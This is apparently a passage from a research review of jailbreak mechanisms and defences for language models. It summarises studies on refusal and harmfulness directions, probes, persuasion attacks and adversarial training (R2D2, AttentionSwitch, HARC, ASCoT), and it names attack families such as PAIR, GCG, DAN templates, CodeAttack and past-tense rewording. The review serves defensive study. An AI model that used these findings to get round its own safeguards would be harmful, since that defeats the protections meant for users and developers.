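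In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In a presentation of the work, Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

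To check that the directions had different effects, the researchers described a harmless request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow, mostly prompting words that express refusal in the context.

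Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, and persuasion often had this effect. Among persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, a detector based on the model's own harmfulness signal flagged 75% as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasion had apparently changed the model's behaviour more often than its assessment of the request. Weiyan Shi, who worked on this study, is also one of Zeng's co-authors.

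Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found three different patterns:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play template | active | suppressed |
| PAIR | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task | suppressed | suppressed |

They found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. The PAIR result conflicts with the idea that every jailbreak works by suppressing refusal, because PAIR's prompts succeeded while the refusal signal was active. It need not contradict Yu, Do and colleagues' measurements, since their refusal feature may include much of what Chua and colleagues count as harmfulness. But it means that two attacks can weaken the same combined feature in different ways.

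*NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting a model's neurons during jailbreaks, offers a little support for this division. In a case study, one expert concluded that some attack families work by the same mechanism, while rewritten instructions, such as those from TAP, work by a different one. TAP is related to PAIR, so this agrees with the earlier finding, but it is a single expert's interpretation.

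Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together on harmful requests, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its answer. They call the method HARC. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the same data in the ordinary way. These are the ASRs before training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after HARC:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
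|---|---|---|
| PAP | 65.5% → 3.7% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 27.5% → 4.0% |
| PAIR | 47.0% → 4.7% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 15.7% → 14.0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 24.5% → 9.0% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 9.0% → 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% → 45.5% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 50.5% → 34.0% |

HARC cut the success rate of PAPs by about 95% or more, but cut CodeAttack's by only 17% on Llama and 18% on Qwen. The researchers explain that linking two signals can't help much when neither is active. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate by about 65%, from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the size of the gap between the two attacks depends on the model.

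Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as HARC against PAIR, which weakens the case that HARC stopped PAIR by linking the signals. Ordinary fine-tuning also made both models refuse many more harmless requests, while HARC made them refuse fewer. Against CodeAttack, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on both models, an example of negative transfer. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed against models that already had HARC.

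These results are easier to reconcile if we separate how a jailbreak works from what it must finally achieve. PAIR, role-play templates and CodeAttack interfere with different parts of the process, but all of them must stop the model from refusing. Changing activations directly can control whether the model refuses, so it works in nearly every case. It is harder for a defence to work if it must first recognise the attack, because the evidence it relies on may be missing.

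### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. If successful jailbreaks share a pattern in these activations, a probe trained to detect successful jailbreaks from some attacks should also detect those from others.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models, and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, training probes on the other nine and testing them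 on the one left out. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they say a universal feature could exist in a form their probes can't detect. The exception was a Mistral model that they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, on which probes did consistently better with unfamiliar attacks.

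The probes may also have failed on unfamiliar attacks because they had only learned to tell the training attacks apart. If half the attacks succeeded 90% of the time and the others 10%, a probe could predict success with 90% accuracy just by recognising the attack, without detecting why an attempt works. It would then have no basis for predicting whether an unfamiliar attack would succeed. Success rates did vary widely in this dataset, with a median of 26% and a rate of over 90% for the best attack on the Mistral model. To rule this explanation out, one could train probes to tell successful from failed attempts within each attack, and test whether they can do the same for other attacks.

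Kirch and colleagues used the probes to adjust the models' activations and could make the models more or less likely to answer plain harmful requests, so the probes had detected something that affects behaviour. Such tests matter because a pattern can distinguish jailbreaks without causing them. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreak and harmless prompts form separate groups in the activations of several models, but did not take this as evidence that the layers involved cause the jailbreak.

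Which jailbreaks work on a model also depends partly on chance differences in training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. The study used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each, and all the models received the same safety training. Runs on the same dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how closely the rates of non-refusal agreed across 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

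| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

A correlation of 0.811 means that about two thirds of the variation between prompts is common to both models, so some jailbreaks are stronger against almost every model. The remaining variation can change which jailbreak works best. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs of models from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of examples in later training.

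These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect may differ in larger ones. But if it holds in larger models too, findings about mechanisms in one model may not apply to another. Two attacks could exploit the same weakness in the first model, while a second model with the same data and safety training has different weaknesses.

### Testing the persuasion theory

Zeng and colleagues' theory is hard to refute if gibberish counts as persuasion. If we call any text persuasive because it makes a model comply, every successful jailbreak is persuasive by definition, and we couldn't use the theory to predict which defences transfer.

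Part of Zeng and colleagues' reasoning also applies only to ordinary language. They suggest that models respond to persuasion because their training data is full of it, and note that the word "persuasion" alone appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. This could explain why an emotional appeal works, but not why a string of gibberish does, since people don't use gibberish to persuade one another.

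Testing whether different jailbreaks all work by persuasion requires a definition of persuasion that doesn't depend on whether the prompt works. One option is to count a prompt as persuasive only if a human reader could identify a reason, an emotional appeal or social pressure in it. Persuasion in this sense should still work after rewording, as PAPs often did when ChatGPT paraphrased them. GCG strings stopped working when paraphrased, so they don't count as persuasion under this definition.

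The theory also predicts that a model that resists persuasion will resist other jailbreaks. The Claude results count against this. Claude-2 resisted PAPs but not public templates, and in Franco's tests of newer Claude models, resistance to PAPs and resistance to TAP changed separately. A supporter of the theory could reply that the templates used a kind of persuasion missing from the PAPs, but would then need to specify what kind before seeing the results.

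Research on people suggests more precise predictions. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then makes a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the human evidence, which shows that the effect depends on the same person making both requests and appearing to make a concession. If models respond to the social content of the exchange, changing who makes the second request should weaken the effect. If they respond only to the wording, the change should matter much less. The same paper cites an experiment in which seven classic principles of influence raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. This is good evidence that persuasion works on models, but it doesn't show that other jailbreaks also work by persuasion.

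The anti-persuasion system prompt still needs the control described earlier, a cautious sentence that does not mention persuasion. A fuller experiment would measure persuasion and caution separately. Researchers could write perhaps 30 system prompts that vary in how strongly they mention each, and take three measurements for every prompt:

- How much it reduces the model's susceptibility to harmless persuasion, such as pressure to accept a wrong answer in arithmetic.
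- How much it raises refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.
- How much it reduces the success of PAPs, PAIR, GCG and templates, with each attack run afresh.

For each attack, they could then estimate:

reduction in attack success = a + b × (gain in resistance to persuasion) + c × (gain in caution)

If the persuasion theory is right, b should be clearly above zero for every attack, including GCG. If general caution explains the transfer, b should be near zero for GCG and c should be positive. A positive b for PAPs alone would mean that resisting persuasion helps mainly against persuasion.

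Ball and colleagues' method would allow a second test inside the model. One could make a persuasion vector from persuasive and neutral versions of harmless requests, such as asking someone to quit smoking, with both versions equal in length. Neither version would contain a harmful request or a jailbreak, so the vector could not simply point back towards a plain harmful request. If subtracting it stopped GCG much more often than subtracting a random vector did, that would be real evidence for the claim that gibberish persuades models. If it stopped PAPs but not GCG, persuasion would be one cause of jailbreaks among several.

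## Safety training on one kind of attack

Summarisers, filters and defensive prompts leave the model as it is. Adversarial training changes the model itself: developers generate attacks that work on it, train it to refuse them, and repeat. If the loss is high when the model is likely to comply, the aim is to find model weights that minimise:

average over harmful requests of [maximum over attack prompts of the loss]

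The attack procedure does the maximisation by searching for the prompt that works best against the current model, and training does the minimisation. In practice, the search covers only prompts that the chosen procedure can produce. Training against GCG exposes a model to the worst strings GCG could find, but may never expose it to an emotional appeal.

### Fixed and regenerated attacks

The simplest form of adversarial training uses a fixed set of attacks throughout. Jain and colleagues tried this with harmful prompts, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of such simpler methods as negative. One likely reason is that a model can learn to refuse the particular attacks in the set while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

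Regenerating the attacks against the current model avoids this problem but takes far more compute. A training run needs thousands of prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes about 20 minutes on a single A100 (a data-centre GPU) to produce one prompt against a model with seven billion parameters.

Developers can save time by updating old attacks instead of starting from scratch. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) keep a pool of jailbreaks that begins with 200 templates and strategies. At each step they sample prompts from the pool, measure how likely the current model is to refuse each one, and drop those it already refuses. They then make new attacks by altering the harmful requests in the remaining prompts. Because the pool mixes five jailbreak methods, the study doesn't isolate the effect of training on one.

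### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already found that image classifiers that resist one kind of distortion are often vulnerable to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some tasks no classifier can resist several kinds at once.

Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. There are two attackers:

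- The first may change every feature, but each by no more than 2η.
- The second may change features by any amount, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. For an input labelled +1, the weak features add up to about 200. A classifier that uses this sum is safe from the second attacker, who can only lower it to 198. But the first attacker can subtract 0.04 from every feature, which takes the sum to −200 and reverses the answer. A classifier that uses the strong feature is safe from the first attacker, who can barely move that feature, but not from the second, who can use the whole budget to change it from +1 to −1.

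Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates against the two attackers on this task average at least 50%, and a classifier that always answers +1 would average exactly that. They point out that the task is much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not rule out a photograph classifier that resists both attackers.

They found a smaller trade-off on real images. One model, trained only against small changes to every pixel, correctly classified 71.0% of test images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose either that attack or one that limits the total change. Training against both attacks raised accuracy to 61.1%, but models trained against only one of them scored at least 66.2% against that attack. Across the experiments, training against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of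 error under attack compared with training against each alone.

Transfer also depended on which attack the model was trained against. A model trained only against attacks with a limit on total change kept 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either attack, compared with 16.4% for the model trained only against the other attack.

Two further results from image classifiers matter for jailbreaks. A CIFAR10 model trained against both pixel changes and rotations with shifts got 65.7% of images right when the attacker had to pick one type of change, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. A model trained against three kinds of pixel change on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seemed to resist all of them, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that don't use gradients. Training had made the loss flat around many images, so gradient-based attacks couldn't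 find the harmful changes that existed nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes the general problem as overfitting to the training perturbation. The problem also occurs outside image recognition. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, trained a malware detector against two attacks separately. The first changes the numbers the detector reads, and the second rewrites parts of the program without altering what it does. Before training, the first attack succeeded 100% of the time and the second 13%. Training against the same attack cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but did not give any protection against the other attack.

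These results don't apply directly to jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier has to leave the picture looking much the same, while a jailbreak can be any text. Mazeika and colleagues add that adversarial training against jailbreaks restricts what a model may output, whereas training on distorted images makes its answers less sensitive to small changes in the input. The conflict in Tramèr and Boneh's proof also has no obvious counterpart in jailbreaks, because the right response to a bomb-making request is a refusal whether the request comes with gibberish or a sad story. The more likely drawback of covering many jailbreaks is over-refusal.

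### R2D2: training against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues built Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) to make regenerated GCG attacks affordable. They keep a pool of 180 attack prompts and carry on improving the same ones as the model changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, using the current model.
3. Update the model to make the harmful opening less likely and a standard refusal more likely.
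4. Train on ordinary conversations in the same update, so that the model stays useful.

Step 3 uses two losses, where P is the probability that the model gives to a reply:

away loss = −log(1 − P(harmful opening | attack prompt))

toward loss = −log P(refusal | attack prompt)

Every 50 steps, the procedure replaces a fifth of the pool with new prompts to keep the attacks varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, and updated 4,000 prompts. Running GCG from scratch each time, at 20 minutes per prompt, would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

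Mazeika and colleagues started with the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had made from the same base with much of the same code. The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests and includes Llama-2 7B, which had ordinary safety training, for comparison.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction | Llama-2 7B |
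|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% | 32.5% |
| Hand-written | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% | 0.8% |
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% | 0.5% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% | 9.3% |

GCG had lower success rates against R2D2 than against any other model in the comparison, and every attack did worse on R2D2 than on Zephyr. But R2D2's protection against PAP, PAIR and TAP was weak. Mazeika and colleagues note that robustness improved least against the attacks least like GCG, and suggest that robust models may need training on several different attacks. Llama-2, which was never trained against GCG, resisted every other attack in the table much better than R2D2 did.

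The 79% reduction for hand-written jailbreaks may simply reflect the model learning to refuse harmful requests, rather than transfer from training on GCG. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with plain requests about as often as with hand-written jailbreaks. R2D2 cut both rates by almost the same proportion. A better control would be a second copy of Mistral trained to refuse plain requests, with no GCG strings, but the experiment did not include one.

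The 200 requests that need no accompanying text give a clearer picture, because R2D2 refused nearly all of them when they were stated plainly:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| PAP | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |

R2D2 refused 99% of plain requests and resisted GCG completely, but PAIR still succeeded against it more than half the time. PAPs also worked better than plain requests only after the safety training. On Zephyr, the model before that training, they did much worse than plain requests, probably because a persuasive rewording often softens the question and produces an answer that the judge doesn't count. On R2D2, they succeeded about 20 times as often as plain requests.

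Zeng and colleagues' original PAPs might have done even better. Their trained paraphraser was not public, so Mazeika and colleagues instructed another model to write the prompts, using only the five most effective techniques. Mazeika and colleagues' figure is also an average over attempts, so an attacker who tried all five techniques on each request would do at least as well and probably better. They left out Masterkey because the code for the full method was not available.

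Gradient masking could explain the GCG result. GCG follows gradients, and Mazeika and colleagues found that it could no longer reach a low loss on R2D2, which would also happen if training had flattened the loss. PAIR doesn't use gradients and still worked, which fits this explanation. However, hand-written jailbreaks don't use gradients either, and they mostly failed, so masking can't explain all of R2D2's robustness. These were all standard attacks, not tailored to R2D2.

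Even without a jailbreak, refusal spread only partly to a different kind of request. Another 100 requests came with a passage of text, such as a description of the intended recipient of a misleading email. When these requests were stated plainly, R2D2 complied with 48.0% of them, compared with 86.0% for Zephyr, a reduction of 44%. The reduction for requests without a passage was 99%.

The training reduced general ability only slightly. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, while Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model built on the same base model, scored 6.5. However, MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

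### AttentionSwitch: training without any jailbreaks

The R2D2 results suggest that training on one attack gives narrow protection. The *AttentionSwitch* results described earlier suggest otherwise, since training on one kind of harmful prompt worked about as well as training on three.

AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads and multiplies each one's output by a number between 0.2 and 5, to weaken or strengthen it. A small learned formula calculates this number from the head's query vector, so it can differ from one token to the next. The training examples determine which heads to select and how to scale them. Scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates the answer.

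Each single-kind version used just 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The harmful prompts came with refusals modelled on the undefended model's own, and the harmless prompts with its normal answers. The table shows the share of attacks rejected, averaged over five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Harmful training prompts | Plain request | Hand-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine tests |
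|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Hand-written only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| GCG only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the prompts, so only part of the 96.4% rejection rate is due to the training. Training on plain requests cut the number of successful attacks by about 88%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the models refused rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

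The version trained on plain requests sees no jailbreaks in training, so any transfer to them must come from the model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests. A defence trained on GCG might instead learn to notice gibberish, which might or might not help against persuasion. The models already had the ability to refuse harmful requests, since they rejected 90.4% of plain ones. AttentionSwitch seems to strengthen that ability enough for it to work despite the jailbreak text. This fits the idea that jailbreaks add text around requests the model would otherwise refuse, or that they weaken a shared signal, better than the idea that each attack needs its own remedy.

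The starting models may also explain some of the difference from R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG strings to teach a base model to refuse, whereas AttentionSwitch began with chat models that could already refuse. But training on plain requests does not always work this well. In Yu, Do and colleagues' experiments on the refusal feature, it cut GCG's success on a Mistral chat model by only 9%.

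The results of training on a few examples depend heavily on the training method. *AttentionSwitch* also reports results from ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's weights on 30 examples, half of them harmful prompts of three kinds. The resulting models rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same share as with the AttentionSwitch method, but they gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of harmless prompts, so most of their apparent robustness came from a loss of usefulness.

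The averages also give heavy weight to GCG and its relatives, which use an optimiser to find strings token by token and make up six of the nine tests. Another test uses plain requests, which are not jailbreaks. PAIR is the only attack in which a model writes fluent prompts, and none of the tests uses PAPs. The held-out families were not entirely held out, because the developers chose the training settings using a small set of plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. PAIR played no part in that choice, so it is the cleanest test of transfer.

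### Whether AttentionSwitch faced new attacks or old ones

The main tests probably used the same prompts, written for the undefended models, with and without the defence. *AttentionSwitch* does not state this outright, but it is the simplest explanation for the reported scores. In a separate experiment, GCG and PAIR ran directly against the defended models. The undefended models' scores in that experiment exactly match those in the main tests, for both attacks and all five models.

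The separate experiment also used the version trained on 15 plain requests, so the two sets of results can be compared. These are the shares of attacks that the models failed to reject, again averaged over the five models:

| Attack | No defence | Main test, probably replayed | Attack run on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

Between two and a half and three times as many attacks succeeded when they were run afresh. The relative reduction in attack success fell from 85% to 64% for GCG and from 88% to 64% for PAIR. That is still substantial protection from a defence trained without any jailbreaks.

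The result on Llama-3.1 was much worse than the average. In the main test, the defence cut PAIR's success rate from 28.5% to 1.7%, a 94% reduction. But when PAIR ran a fresh attack using the defended model's replies, it succeeded 21.7% of the time, only 24% less often than against the undefended model. On Vicuna, the fresh attack still failed more than 92% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues' PAIR results are uncertain in the same way, but we can't tell from AttentionSwitch how much better a fresh attack would have done in their tests, because AttentionSwitch is too different from a summariser.

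### Requests in the past tense

Strengthening a model's refusal of plain requests helps against reworded ones only if the model treats the two as the same request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite harmful requests to ask how people used to do something instead of how to do it. This is a very small change, and the rewritten requests contained no role-play, persuasion or gibberish.

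GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the original requests. This rose to 88% when each request was tried in up to 20 past-tense rewordings. The extra attempts explain some of the increase, but repeating a request that a model almost always refuses would not normally raise compliance close to 88%. Future-tense rewordings worked less well, which suggests that the models had learned to treat questions about history as harmless, a simple case of mismatched generalisation.

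Andriushchenko and Flammarion also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that included refusals of past-tense requests, and it learned to refuse them. Developers who know about a gap like this can therefore close it. The 88% was measured on a model from 2024, and developers have had two years since then to add such examples to their training data, so it should not be read as a current rate. Models from 2025 and 2026 have to be tested individually. If one refuses past-tense requests, its refusals may generalise better, or its developers may have trained it on this particular rewording.

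## Safety training meant for attacks not yet seen

Developers can't list every future rewording of an attack, so several recent methods are designed to work on unseen attacks too. They mostly do this by training the model on a wider range of attacks or by changing what it learns from each one.

### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tricks. For example, both PAPs and AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that discovers its own strategies, sometimes present a harmful request as academic work. If most attacks share tricks in this way, a model that has learned to resist the tricks should also resist new combinations of them. Ruoxi Jia, who worked on this study, is one of Zeng's co-authors.

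The researchers tested the idea in four steps:

1. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the attacks in 32 papers, which date from November 2022 to November 2024.
2. They set a cut-off of 15 August 2024 and used only the earlier attacks to build a dictionary.
3. They merged overlapping skills into about 397 basic ones, or primitives, and had language models write a readable description of each.
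4. They tried to reconstruct each skill found in the later attacks from the primitives.

Sparse dictionary learning, the general technique behind this, usually represents each item as a vector x and approximates it with a weighted sum of dictionary entries d:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇

"Sparse" means that nearly all the weights w are zero. On average, a skill from the later attacks needed only about five to seven primitives. The dictionary explained later skills better as it drew on more attacks, until the improvement levelled off. Dabas and colleagues take this as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

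### Whether a good description makes a good defence

There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from a dictionary of 397, even before choosing weights, so a close match to a new skill may not be surprising. A useful control would be to reconstruct skills unrelated to jailbreaks, such as ways of asking for a recipe. If the dictionary fitted those equally well, its fit to new attacks would be poor evidence that attackers reuse old tricks.

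The test also covered only about three months of later attacks, because the papers end in November 2024. Attacks published so close together often build on the same earlier work. A dictionary made in 2024 might fit the attacks of 2026 less well.

Even a perfect description of the primitives would not guarantee a defence, because a defender has to recognise harmful requests hidden in combinations of skills it has not yet seen. The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 397 primitives, there are 78,606 pairs and more than ten million sets of three. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a game in which an attacker combines skills such as role-play and metaphor to hide the purpose of a request. It finds that the attacker has an inherent advantage and can often create many more combinations than a defender can monitor. It also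 derives an optimal defence, so defending is still worthwhile.

Better evidence comes from training models and then attacking them. Dabas and colleagues' method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites harmful requests with combinations of primitives and trains the model on the results. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that gives the speaker authority. They report that Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B became substantially more robust to unseen attacks after this training, including attacks spread over several turns, while over-refusal stayed low. On their project page, they also report that an ASCoT model resisted most attack families better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

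The comparison with o4-mini can't show what caused the improvement, because the two models differ in far more than their safety training. A more relevant finding is that covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding more data did not. Dabas and colleagues also found that models needed to train on larger combinations to resist more complex attacks. Both findings support training on varied combinations, even if the dictionary is a poor theory of where jailbreaks come from.

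### Widening the attacks on a filter

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on a wider range of attacks helps against jailbreak families left out of training. They trained a filter and left the model it protects unchanged. Their attack program starts with 50 jailbreak strategies. It adds others from public sources, creates new ones by altering and combining those it has, and keeps only strategies that succeed often enough against a test model. In each round, the program attacks the current filter, which then trains on the resulting prompts.

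The table shows how often attacks from families outside the training data got past the filter.

| Filter | ASR on held-out families |
|---|---|
| Early version, 50 strategies | 54% |
| Later version, pool kept at 50 | 49% |
| Later version, growing pool, no feedback from the current filter | 38% |
| Later version, pool grown to 200, with feedback | 26% |

The attack success rate fell by only 9% in relative terms with the pool fixed at 50, but by 52% with a growing pool and feedback. The wider pool contributed 11 percentage points and the feedback 12. This is good evidence that coverage helps with unfamiliar attacks, although about a quarter of them still passed. An attack that passes a filter may still fail, because the model behind the filter can refuse.

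Broad coverage can cause over-refusal if the filter learns to treat all elaborate prompts as harmful. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying the same disguises to harmless requests and training the filter to let them through. The finished filter passed 80% of a set of harmless requests designed to test over-refusal. This fell to 59% when they left the harmless training requests undisguised, and to 25% when they removed those requests. The harmless examples used to tune Zeng and colleagues' summariser served a similar purpose.

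### Which attacks are worth training on

Developers can't train a model on every attack, so they have to choose which ones to use. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacks that succeed most often also make the best training material. The paper defines v(S) as the value to the defender of a set of attacks S, measured by building a defence from those attacks and testing it. An attack's contribution depends on which others are already in the set, since a model may learn the same thing from two similar attacks.

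The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging an attack's contribution over every possible order of adding the attacks. For attack i out of n:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of attacks that leaves out attack i, and |S| is the number of attacks in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the attacks in which exactly those in S come before i. Zhou, Lu and colleagues call the result AttackSHAP.

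As an invented example, suppose A and B are two similar templates and C is a past-tense rewording. A and B are each worth 0.4 alone, and the pair is also worth 0.4. C adds 0.3 to any set.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
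| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.2** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

A developer who can train on only two attacks and judges each one alone would pick templates A and B, which are worth 0.4 together. But C has the highest Shapley value, and C with either template is worth 0.7.

An exact calculation requires the value of every possible set of attacks. For ten attacks, that means building and testing 1,024 defences. Zhou, Lu and colleagues therefore train a small model to predict the values from a sample of sets. With a sample of 150 sets, its predictions for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of about 0.91 with the measured values.

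Their best-known comparison is simpler and doesn't use Shapley values. They took ten kinds of attack and measured how often each succeeded on an undefended Llama-3-8B. Then they built a separate defence from each kind of attack alone. These defences were examples placed in the model's prompt, with no fine-tuning. Three of the ten attacks show how the rankings differed:

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR rank | Value for defence | Value rank |
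|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG and similar) | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the ten attacks was 0.215, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. An attack's success rate was therefore a poor guide to its value for defence in this experiment. But with only ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.75, so a strong relationship remains possible. The ranks also exaggerate the differences in value, since first and seventh place are only 0.058 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking based on examples in one model's prompt may also not hold when developers fine-tune a model.

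The role-play result is still interesting because those prompts never worked as attacks. The examples may have helped by reinforcing the model's refusal of harmful requests, whatever text surrounds them. This would fit *AttentionSwitch*, where training on plain requests alone gave broad protection. If failed attacks can be useful for training, Qi and colleagues' attack program may discard useful examples by keeping only strategies that succeed.

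A second experiment, which put examples in Ministral-3-8B's prompt, had more mixed results on attack success rate (ASR). The experiment's score gives 80% of the weight to reducing ASR and 20% to avoiding over-refusal.

| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ASR | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Search for the most valuable set | 0.85 | 0.94 |

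Choosing attacks by their success rate (ASR) did slightly worse than choosing at random when picking two attacks, but much better when picking four. The search did best in both cases, but it had an unfair advantage because it chose its sets using the same score that the table reports. A fairer comparison would choose the attacks using one set of tests and score them on another.

### Reacting to a single example

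Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accept that some new attacks will succeed and try to block them soon afterwards. Their method assumes that a developer can detect a successful jailbreak. A language model then writes imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 attempts per attack strategy. In the most successful version, the developer fine-tunes a filter on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, then adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly unchanged.

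Peng and colleagues tested a fine-tuned filter against six strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. With one example of each strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts from the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants of them. The PAIR variant added misspellings, random characters and translated words, and the cipher variant replaced the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes with Morse code.

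Training the filter on imitations lowered the average ASR across the original strategies and the variants from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with the largest number. On the original strategies, a set of text-matching rules did almost as well as fine-tuning, but the rules lost much more of their effect on the variants, probably because they matched surface features that the variants changed.

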